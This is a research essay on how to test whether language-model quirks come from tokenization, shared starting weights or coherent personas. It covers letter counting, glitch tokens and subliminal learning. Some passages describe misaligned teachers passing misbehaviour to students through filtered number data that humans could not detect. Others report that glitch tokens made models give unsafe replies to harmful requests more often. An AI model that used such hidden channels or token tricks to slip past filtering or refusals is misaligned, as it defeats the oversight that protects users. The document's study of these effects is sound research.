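Models do learn a good deal about the characters inside their tokens. Llama 3 8B takes every number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so its input never shows the separate digits of 571. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) examined the model's mistakes in addition. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80% had only one wrong digit. A model that represented only the rough size of each number would more often be off by a few units. The model therefore seems to recover the digits that its input hides, so "the model can't see the letters" is never a complete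 explanation of a mistake.

### Running the test

The easiest way to change how a word is split into tokens is to add a space or a hyphen, but this also changes the text, and a model might respond to "sour dough" as a typing error. Another way is to ask the model to spell the word first, but this also breaks the task into easier steps. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), ChatGPT running GPT-4 or GPT-4o correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" after listing its letters. It could have succeeded because each letter had its own place in the text or because the steps were easier.

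A cleaner method is to give the model the same string split into different tokens. For example, "sourdough" could be split into "sour" and "dough", or into nine single letters. Since the text is identical, any difference in the output reflects the model's sensitivity to tokenization, as *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) points out. The investigator has to supply the tokens directly, which usually requires a model with public weights.

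Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B added and subtracted ten-digit numbers correctly 36.5% of the time with its usual tokens, and 70.2% of the time when they grouped the digits in threes from the right.

This method needs controls because an unfamiliar split can make the model worse at everything. Across 20 standard tests with randomly split text, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, but OLMo 2 7B kept only 73.1%. If a quirk disappears, the investigator should check that the model can still handle ordinary questions split in the same way. Zheng and colleagues also found evidence that models perceive re-split text as misspelled. Base models continued it with misspellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin", while assistants mostly replied fluently. A persona might therefore react to an apparently careless writer, so a prompt with real spelling mistakes is a useful second control.

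The next step is to keep the tokenization the same and change the meaning. For example, 9.11 is smaller than 9.9 as a decimal, but version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. A quirk that comes only from the tokens should be the same in both settings. The investigator should confirm that the new context hasn't changed the tokenization, since even an adjacent space can change it.

The last step is to try a model with another tokenizer, or one that reads bytes or characters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) notes that ByT5 and CANINE, two models of the latter kind, handle character-level tasks more robustly, though few products use such designs. These models also differ from ordinary ones in their data and training, so tokenization is only one possible reason a quirk might be missing from them. If the quirk is present in one of them, token boundaries aren't necessary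 for it.

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Re-splitting removes the quirk and leaves other abilities intact | The split is part of the cause |
| Re-splitting has no effect, but changing the meaning does | The model is responding to meaning |
| Both changes have an effect | The split and the meaning both contribute |
| Neither change has an effect | The cause is elsewhere, such as a habit of giving one answer |
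| A model that reads bytes has the same quirk | Token boundaries are not necessary for the quirk |

In the sourdough example, suppose the grandmother stories disappear when the user types "sour dough" but remain when "sourdough" is tokenized as nine separate letters. Then the visible space would be causing the change, and the token-based explanation would be wrong.

### Miscounted letters

In 2024, "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" became the standard example of a question that language models get wrong. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words and found a significant failure rate. The usual explanation, that tokens hide the letters, is only partly right.

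When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B each letter as a separate token, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. About four-fifths of the errors remained. The unfamiliar input may have caused some of these, but other evidence also suggests that models have trouble with counting itself. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word, and that the frequency of the word or its tokens made no difference.

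In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the correct letter count inside small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Their 10,000 questions had the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, typically "1". Yet simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside each layer could read the correct count from the early and middle layers, even for new words. Components near the end of the network then lowered the probability of the right answer. At least in these models, the letter count was still recoverable after tokenization.

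Larni and colleagues make a stronger case that tokenization matters, by asking models how many characters a string contains. Without examples or written reasoning, the models were correct on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token and 46.2% of those that took six or more. But words with more tokens are usually longer, and length alone could make their characters harder to count.

The benchmark's other comparison handles length better. In five of the six tasks, it pairs English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces (1.9 characters on average, against 3.2 for English). Random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a statistically clear difference, as we would expect if large tokens hide letters. The effect is real but far from universal, since the other 172 comparisons showed no clear difference.

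Letter-level errors persist in 2026, although larger models make fewer of them. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy at counting characters rose from 69.8% for the smallest model to 95.8% for the largest when the prompt included four worked examples. In May, Google's AI Overviews wrongly found an "f" in "Google" (Divya, 2026, *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?*).

Investigators should test letter counting on new words, because a correct count of the r's in the famous "strawberry" example is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. ChatGPT's official account announced in April 2026 that the chatbot could finally count them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did so, but then found only two r's in "cranberry", which has three. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes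 similar failures by ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 on slight variants of the strawberry question, and presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original.

In September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, even after correctly spelling it aloud. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* that an OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, rather than GPT-6. Spelling the word should have made the letters available, so the mistake looks more like a failure to count than an effect of tokenization, although a speech system may represent spoken letters differently from written ones. The stubbornness is a separate quirk, and its content is much more human-like.

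### The claim that 9.11 exceeds 9.9

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to tokenization. Tokenizers often split 9.11 into "9", ".", "11" and 9.9 into "9", ".", "9". The model then compares the last tokens and ranks 9.11 higher because 11 is greater than 9.

But children learning decimals often make the same mistake even though they see every digit, because they treat the digits after the point as a whole number. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints Qwen2.5 7B's reasoning about 9.11 and 9.8, which includes the step "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." Qwen2.5's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so the error doesn't require "11" to be a single token.

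Transluce, a research laboratory, found another cause in 2024 using Monitor, its tool for showing which of a model's neurons (small computing units) are active on a prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B compared 9.8 with 9.11, the active neurons included some associated with dates, among them the September 11 attacks, and others with Bible verses. Switching off such neurons tended to correct the answer. These associations fit the error, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. The tokens were the same before and after the intervention, so the way the numbers were split cannot fully explain the error, which came partly from what the numbers mean in other contexts. The evidence is limited because an automatic procedure had labelled the neurons, and switching them off may have had other effects.

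The wording around the numbers may matter too. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that the error depends on the prompt's format, and tests the same Llama model on a plain question and on the same question with "Q:" in front. This is a good way to change the format while keeping the numbers and their tokenization fixed.

A further test would be to ask the model whether 347.11 or 347.9 is larger. No month or Bible chapter has the number 347, so the error should become rarer if dates and verses cause it. If the model is just comparing 11 with 9, the error should be as common as before.

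It is unclear how common this error still is in 2026. Marks and colleagues used it as an example in February, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* described it in August as one of the most pervasive failures of its kind. But the experiments described here used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024, so they do not show whether the leading models of late 2026 still make this error.

### Glitch tokens

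*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) brought wide attention to glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that trigger bizarre output. Rumbelow and Watkins found a set of them that disrupted GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and one of the models reliably insulted Watkins. Later that year, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) described a string that GPT-4 repeated as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string may come from the name of a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting.

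*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces such tokens to differences between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. A username can occur often enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token, yet be nearly or completely absent from the model's training text. Training then hardly adjusts the weights for that token, so they encode little about what it stands for.

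Recent models still have glitch tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B. For each glitch token, they searched for other tokens that spell the same string and gave the model those instead. This fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average, without changing the model. For example, when a model was given "fortawesome" as one token, it described a game about building forts. When it was given the replacement tokens, it correctly described a library of icons.

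Tang and colleagues use a broad definition, which covers any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters in. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary met this definition, so most of these tokens are much milder cases than the ones from 2023. When the researchers counted only the tokens that a model could not repeat, their method still repaired 82.2% of them.

Searching for a good split mattered a lot. In the three models where the researchers just undid the last join that had formed each token, they repaired only 38% to 44%. So an investigator who tries one alternative split and sees no change hasn't ruled out a token effect.

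Tang and colleagues also cite Claude Opus 5 as a model with glitch tokens, but that case seems to have a different cause. In July 2026, the LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reported that the words "see the below", followed by a dash, could make Claude produce long, strange documents. These are ordinary words, and the post's author suspected that the model was continuing the text as if it were an unfinished prompt.

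*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), a post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports that a message of three hyphens often produced a whole story or essay, while two hyphens produced a polite note that the message looked empty. That contrast suggests a token effect, but a pair of hash signs and a row of underscores also produced documents, and like three hyphens, both have a function in Markdown, a common system for formatting text. The strongest evidence came from sending the same hyphens in a different context. Without any instructions, they produced a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 trials. After an instruction that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, they produced none in 24 trials. The model seems to have been responding to what the marks implied about the kind of text it was in, which is a meaningful cause, though few people would answer three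 hyphens with a short story.

### Does a token effect show what the model wants?

Gemma 4 31B says that "undeclared" has 11 letters instead of 10. The way the word is split into tokens may well be the cause, and humans don't read text as tokens. But nothing in the mistake suggests an unusual goal. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author who doesn't know enough to write a character well, so the persona reading predicts human-like intentions but allows very unhuman mistakes.

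Human perception also depends on the format of the input. People who count the letter f in a passage often miss the ones in "of", because they tend to read short, common words as units. They also find 8,492,079,913 easier to work with than 8492079913. Zheng and colleagues grouped digits the same way when they nearly doubled Llama's accuracy. We don't infer from these effects that people have strange motives. Sensitivity to format is human-like, even if sensitivity to token boundaries isn't. But a person can look at the letters again after a mistake, whereas a model has to recall them or write them out.

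Both readings therefore predict that a system that reads tokens will make mistakes about letters, so such mistakes give us almost no evidence about its motives. The test is more useful for quirks that look like preferences. If a cooking assistant tells grandmother stories only when "sourdough" is split into particular tokens, a sentimental character is a poor explanation. Token effects might also help pass preferences from one model to another. One proposed explanation of subliminal learning is "token entanglement", in which raising the probability of one token also raises that of another.

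The split can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 such requests per model, and the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them. With replacement tokens that spelled the same text, the figure fell to 6.1%. The persona reading can explain this if the models misunderstood the requests, as a person may agree to something they have misheard. It explains the result less well if a model understood a request and helped anyway, because its refusal would have depended on something other than what the user asked for. An investigator could distinguish these cases by asking the model to restate each request in its own words under both splits.

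## Testing whether the quirk depends on shared starting weights

A quirk can also depend on the model's starting weights. If a model learned a quirk from the meaning of its training text, another model trained on the same text should be able to learn it too. If only models with the same starting weights can learn it, the text carries the quirk in a form that depends on those weights, and a person could not have picked it up by reading. An investigator can test this by repeating the training from different starting weights and checking whether the quirk returns. Research on subliminal learning has used this test the most, and it also shows that the results can easily mislead.

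### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls. They asked it for sequences of numbers such as "285, 574, 384" and discarded every reply that didn't fit a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on only the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls. The student's preference for owls rose substantially across many questions.

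Fine-tuning on almost any data can shift a model's answers to open-ended questions, so the experiment needs a control. Cloud and colleagues trained a second student on numbers that the original model had produced without any instruction. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used the same control when they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and a preference for cats. They collected 2,000 answers from each model about its favourite animal. The original model chose cats 3.1% of the time, the control student 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher 91.1%, so the increase came from the teacher's preference rather than from training on numbers alone.

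Cloud and colleagues checked whether the numbers contained a hint of the hidden trait. Language models could not reliably detect the trait in the data, and the researchers found no sign of it when they read many examples themselves. The effect appeared for several animals and trees, and also when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems instead of listing numbers. A misaligned teacher also passed on its broad misbehaviour through number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

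Transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, gives a slightly looser condition, that the base models be the same or "behaviourally matched".

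### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, one sufficiently small step of imitation moves it towards the teacher, whatever the training data.

Suppose that learning to love owls changed the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*, a list with one entry per weight. Let *f* be the outputs that the original model gives on the number prompts, and let *J* be a table recording how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small *d*, the teacher's outputs on the number prompts are approximately:

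f(teacher) ≈ f(start) + J d

The student starts from the original weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by J d. Gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, then changes the student's weights by:

s = η Jᵀ J d

Here Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the two changes, we take their inner product, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive inner product means that the changes point less than a right angle apart:

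d · s = η dᵀ Jᵀ J d = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The last expression is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. At this level of approximation, it is zero only if the teacher's new preference left its outputs on the number prompts unchanged. The argument doesn't involve owls or what the prompts mean. If the teacher's change was a small step of gradient descent that strengthened its preference for owls, then the student's step also can't weaken the student's preference for owls, again to a first approximation.

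Suppose a model has two weights, and its output on a number prompt rises by 1 for each unit added to the first and by 2 for each unit added to the second. Training the teacher to love owls raised its weights by 0.3 and 0.1, so its output on the number prompt rose by 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student raises its first weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and its second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10. The inner product of the teacher's and student's changes is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.025. This is positive, so the student has moved partly in the same direction as the teacher, although it hasn't copied the teacher's change, since its second weight moved more than its first.

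Now give the student a different start, with its own outputs f′ and its own table J′. Its step becomes:

s = η J′ᵀ (f(start) − f′(start) + J d)

The first two terms in the bracket are the difference between the two original models, which is unrelated to owls and may be much larger than J d. Even if that difference were zero, the inner product would be η (J′d) · (J d), which is no longer a square and can be negative. Suppose the second model's output rises by 1 for each unit of its first weight and falls by 4 for each unit of its second. The student would change its weights by 0.05 and −0.20, and the inner product would be 0.015 − 0.020 = −0.005, so imitating the teacher would move this student slightly away from the teacher's change. If the two models have different numbers of weights, the inner product isn't defined.

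The theorem guarantees movement towards the teacher only under a certain condition and for one small step. The movement need not be large, and transfer between models with different starts is still possible. Real training takes thousands of steps. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to many steps by separating a part that keeps the non-negative form from two disturbances, which they argue tend to average out. When they measured the alignment in a small network, it was noisy from step to step but stayed positive.

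### Learning to read digits from noise

That small network classified handwritten digits in a version of another experiment by Cloud and colleagues. It has one output for each of the ten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled images of digits, using only the digit outputs. This training also changes the extra outputs, because all the outputs depend on the same inner layer. The student starts from the same random weights and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without any digit images or labels.

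In Li and colleagues' version, this student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly. A student with different starting weights got 9.52% right, about what guessing would give. The researchers also froze parts of the student to find where it picked up the skill. Training only the weights leading to the extra outputs left accuracy at 8.37%, the same as with no training, while training only the inner layer raised it to 73.11%.

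A persona can't explain this result, because the network had never processed any text. Subliminal learning can therefore happen without a persona to learn. Language models may still work differently, because their weights already contain many personas before the teacher and student diverge.

Random input also worked better than meaningful input. Students learned more about digits from matching the extra outputs on noise than on real images of digits. With the Qwen teacher that preferred cats, the student chose cats 90.8% of the time after training on replies to random numbers, 63.1% after replies to gibberish and 34.3% after replies to medical questions. If students picked up the preference from faint hints in the text's meaning, we might have expected the medical answers to carry it best, since they have room for such hints.

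### How training settings can hide the effect

Shared starting weights don't always produce visible transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats and had the same starting weights. The students named cats as their favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change, and 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter.

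An adapter of this kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two narrow tables, and the rank is their width. At rank 1, the correction to a table with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns is one column of 3,584 numbers multiplied by one row of the same length, so training adjusts 7,168 numbers instead of about 12.8 million.

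A student with less freedom to change picks up more of the teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because restricting the student favours simple solutions. A student that can change every weight can fit the training sequences in many ways, including memorising them. A tightly restricted student needs one simple change that makes all the sequences more likely, and a shift towards the teacher's preference may be such a change.

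Two further experiments support this. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences never named cats, but it named them about 80% of the time when the researchers added a penalty that kept its adapter weights small. With 500,000 different sequences, students at every tested rank developed a strong preference for cats, as did fully fine-tuned students. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have the same effect on students with high-rank adapters.

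*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the effect depends on the adapter. According to Feng and colleagues, that study compared adapters of different ranks at a single learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer. With tuning, they also transferred some traits that had seemed impossible to transfer. Cloud and colleagues had found that a preference for kangaroos did not pass between Qwen models, but Feng and colleagues transferred it at rank 1 with a suitable learning rate. A preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably.

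The choice of question can hide a quirk too. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when they answered everyday questions or told a short story. So a quirk's failure to appear from new starting weights is weak evidence on its own that it depends on shared weights. The investigator also has to show that the quirk does appear from the original weights with the same amount of data, kind of fine-tuning and questions.

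### Transfer without a shared start

With enough data, a quirk can transfer weakly to a student with a different base model, although early results suggested it wouldn't transfer at all. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama 3.1 8B student on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. Depending on the adapter settings, the Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once, but two smaller runs per student, on 200,000 sequences, showed the same gap.

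Some traits may not transfer between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen teacher trained to count letters passed some of that skill to a Qwen student through answers to unrelated questions. A Nemotron student, built on a different base model, scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

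Comparing Qwen with Llama changes the starting weights, training text, tokenizer and architecture all at once. To separate some of these, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small base models that differ in known ways. The PolyPythias are versions of a 160-million-weight model called Pythia. Some share their random initialization but were trained on the text in a different order, and others differ in both. The study also used OLMo models with a billion weights, some of which were trained on different collections of text. The researchers trained many students under a range of settings and counted how many gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

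| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
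| OLMo, different initialization, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every kind of pair produced more students that beat the controls than chance would explain, so transfer does not require a shared initialization. But transfer was much weaker whenever the teacher and student were not exactly the same model. The medians overstate the typical gain because they leave out the students that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, transfer between different models also tended to be strongest after the student had trained long enough to damage its general ability to predict text.

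The table also helps clarify what "the same start" means. In Pythia, students that shared only their teacher's random initialization did better than those that shared only its data order. In OLMo, a shared initialization gave no advantage over shared text. The theorem concerns the weights at the point where the teacher's and student's training diverges. When both come from one finished base model, those are the weights at the end of pretraining. Two models that began with the same random weights but read their text in a different order have different weights by then, so the guarantee no longer covers them.

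Tang and colleagues found that shared starting weights mattered much less when the student trained on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, instead of on numbers the teacher had written. With the full lists, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those lists include the probabilities of words such as "bear", even where the text never mentions an animal. When the researchers excluded animal names from the comparison between student and teacher, almost none of the preference passed from the Pythia model with 160 million weights to the one with 410 million. Much of this transfer therefore relied on the probabilities of animal names, which are plainly related to the trait.

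Traits can also pass between model families through ordinary prose, and some researchers attribute this to subtle traces of meaning that remain in the text.

### What the student learns

Whether any of this fits the persona reading depends on what changes inside the student. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

The earliest explanation was token entanglement, an accidental link in a model's weights between "owl" and certain numbers. Because of this link, the owl-loving teacher writes those numbers slightly more often, and a student that learns to write them also becomes more likely to write "owl". This explanation gives a persona little role, because the student would be repeating a favoured word and would not need to represent a character who likes owls.

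Entanglement does not seem to fully explain the transfer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, cite an experiment in which transfer survived after the researchers excluded entangled tokens from the training data. The students have acquired something that behaves like a preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues point out that students of a cat-loving teacher never answer "cat" when asked for their least favourite animal, as they might if the word had simply become more likely everywhere. Tang and colleagues likewise found that the trained animal became much more likely in questions about preferences than in arithmetic or general knowledge.

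A simple statistical signal can still produce much of the transfer. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher began its replies with each number. They then built sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or the numbers before it. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger assistants, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

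The second explanation is that the signal is mainly in divergence tokens. At most points in a sequence, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same next number, but at a few points they would write different ones, and the student learns the preference mainly from these. This is compatible with either reading, because it identifies which parts of the data matter but not how learning from them changes the student.

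The third explanation is the most compatible with the persona reading. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the instruction "You love cats" causes in the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. This shift is a direction, and adding it to an ordinary model's internal numbers can make the model favour cats. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student's internal numbers had shifted in a similar direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing its sequences, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, it lost more than half of its preference.

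"You love cats" is an instruction to play a character, so the direction may well represent that character. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* gives a typical student's reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", which sounds more like a cat lover than like a model that overuses one word. Zhao and Zhong (2026) also found, in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, that students sometimes come to prefer something similar to the teacher's favourite. But students can copy random directions too. Blank and colleagues added a random shift to a teacher, trained a student on its output, and found the same shift in the student without any recognisable trait, so copying does not require a persona, even if students sometimes copy one.

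This explanation also has weaknesses. Blank and colleagues found that adding the matching direction could not make any of four animals a Qwen model's favourite, and that preferences for those animals did not pass to students either. They took this as support for their explanation. But Feng and colleagues later got preferences for two of the four, rabbits and frogs, to transfer strongly in the same model by using rank-1 adapters and tuning the learning rate. Tang and colleagues found that a direction's power to change the student predicted transfer in Pythia, but not once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

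Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, suggest how meaningless numbers can push a student towards its teacher's bias. They compared each sequence's probability under an instruction to love an animal with its probability under neutral instructions. Sequences from the biased teacher must be more probable on average under the instruction to love the animal, because the teacher wrote them under that instruction. A student with the same weights assigns the same probabilities, so each sequence tends to push it very slightly towards the state that the instruction would have produced.

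A sequence's difference in probability was only weakly correlated with its effect on the student in a single step (0.05 to 0.27). When the researchers sorted the sequences into ten groups by that difference and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average difference and its student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. In a separate experiment, they penalised movement in this direction while a student learned from a misaligned teacher, and the share of the student's replies that were malicious fell from 29.55% to 6.45%.

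These results allow an unusual version of the persona reading. A person can't tell whether whoever wrote "285, 574, 384" loves owls, but for a model with the teacher's weights, the numbers may be slightly stronger evidence of an owl lover than of anyone else. Training could then shift the student towards the character most likely to have written the data, as Marks and colleagues would expect, but only closely related models could detect the evidence for that character. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown whether number sequences act on the same internal directions as personas do.

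Subliminal learning is compatible with the persona reading if the claim is only that the student ends up enacting an owl-loving assistant. These experiments are strong evidence against the further claim that training changes the character in ways a human reader of the training text could foresee. The preference is ordinary and human-like, but the way the student acquired it has no human counterpart.

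### Repeating the training for another quirk

The same method can test a quirk that nobody planted. The investigator reruns the training that seems to have produced it, first from the original starting weights, then from other starting weights, and finally from a different base model. Each rerun needs a control run that leaves out the suspected cause.

Researchers often describe such reruns as using different seeds, which can be ambiguous. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Changing the fine-tuning seed changes the order of the examples and perhaps the adapter's initial values, but the run still starts from the same pretrained weights. This tests whether the quirk was an accident of one fine-tuning run. Testing whether it depends on the starting weights requires pretraining the model again from a new random initialization, which is too expensive for most groups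 to do with a large model. Small models already pretrained with several seeds, such as the PolyPythias, can be used for this test without that expense, but a large assistant's quirk may not appear in them.

Seed labels can be wrong, so they are worth checking. The PolyPythias include a set of models that are supposed to differ only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues found that these models had not used different initialization seeds, and had to train two new models. Anyone who had relied on the labels could have found perfect agreement between supposedly different starts and concluded that the starting weights don't matter.

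Some models are also better teachers or better students than others. Tang and colleagues found checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining that passed on a preference well but acquired one poorly, and others with the reverse pattern. The product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the two checkpoints were in training, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. A weak result with a new base model might therefore mean only that the new model is a poor student.

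Testing every combination of teacher and student deals with this problem. Suppose a developer trained the cooking assistant on recipes written by an older assistant, after deleting every recipe that mentions a family member, and the new assistant still tells grandmother stories. The investigator uses each of two base models, A and B, to build both a teacher with this habit and a student. For each combination, the investigator measures how much more often the student tells such stories than its control does.

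| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 40 points | 4 points |
| Teacher B | 6 points | 2 points |

If transfer depended only on the quality of the teacher and the student, the product of the two matched results would equal the product of the two mixed results. Here the products are 40 × 2 = 80 and 4 × 6 = 24, so matched pairs have an advantage of about 3.3 to 1, which suggests a signal specific to the weights. The test needs both students because student B learned more from teacher A than from its own teacher, and that result alone would suggest that a shared start makes no difference. If the ratio were close to 1 and both mixed pairs showed a clear effect, the investigator should check the recipes again, because the filter may have missed something that any model could learn from, such as frequent praise for the old way of doing things.

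A quirk's failure to appear shows little when there are only a few runs. If a quirk appears in none of three runs from new starting weights, it could still appear in up to 63% of such runs, because at that rate it would be absent from all three about one time in 20. If it appears in none of 20 runs, the upper limit falls to 14%. Feng and colleagues' comparison of Qwen with Llama is convincing with one run per setting because the gap was so large and appeared again in the smaller runs, but few quirks will give such a clear result.

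A quirk can depend on the starting model and still be human-like. *What am I, if not an AI?*, a LessWrong post, describes using reinforcement learning to reward two assistants for not identifying themselves as language models, without telling them what to be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B took on the same character, a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range of characters, mostly working-class people from rural America. The repeated runs suggest that Mistral's character did not arise by chance, and the comparison with Llama suggests that it depended on something in the starting model. This is consistent with the persona reading, since different earlier training may make different characters easier for a model to adopt.

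Changing the base model is a blunt test because Mistral and Llama differ in their training text and post-training as well as in their weights, and any of these could explain the different characters. Retraining from a new random initialization, with the same text in the same order, is much more informative. If the quirk disappears in run after run while reruns from the original starting weights keep producing it, the text alone can't explain it, and an account based only on human examples becomes less plausible. If the quirk returns from every new initialization, the particular random weights were not the cause, but it may still be alien, because all the runs share a training method that could produce the same unhuman drive each time. Whether other developers' models develop the quirk independently is a separate question.

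Outsiders often don't know which commercial models share starting weights, and models with different names can share them, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 probably do in part. This shared start is the most likely explanation for the transfer between those two models. An investigator who assumed they were independent would have counted the transfer as evidence that starting weights don't matter.

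## Testing whether the quirk is semantically coherent

If a quirk comes from a character, the character's other traits should appear with it. People who talk fondly about their grandmother's kitchen are probably more likely than others to knead dough by hand, but no more likely to prefer window seats. A quirk is semantically coherent when it comes with traits that people would expect of the same character, and not with unrelated ones.

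The comparison with human data measures one behaviour at a time, while this test checks which behaviours change together. It therefore also works for quirks that hardly any real people have, such as a wish to make paperclips, as long as people know what sort of character would have them.

### Running the test

The investigator needs two versions of the model, one with the quirk and one without, and a list of other traits to measure in both. Before the investigator measures them, raters judge how much more likely a person with the quirk is to have each trait than a person without it. The raters must not know how the model behaves. Traits they rate as much more likely are the expected traits, and those they rate as equally likely are the controls.

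Suppose the cooking assistant learned to tell its grandmother stories in one round of fine-tuning, and the investigator compares the model before and after that round. Suppose also that the raters expected the first three traits but not the last three.

| Trait | Group | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends kneading by hand | Expected | 30% | 52% | +22 |
| Measures in pinches and handfuls | Expected | 5% | 19% | +14 |
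| Asks whether the user has eaten | Expected | 1% | 10% | +9 |
| Recommends a window seat | Control | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| Picks heads when asked to name a side of a coin | Control | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| Adds comments to short programs | Control | 60% | 58% | −2 |

The expected traits rose by 15 points on average and the controls by 1, a gap of 14 points. There are 20 ways to pick three traits out of six, and the raters' choice gives the largest gap. If their judgements had nothing to do with the changes, that would happen one time in 20. With six expected traits and six controls, the chance of every expected trait rising more than every control would be only one in 924.

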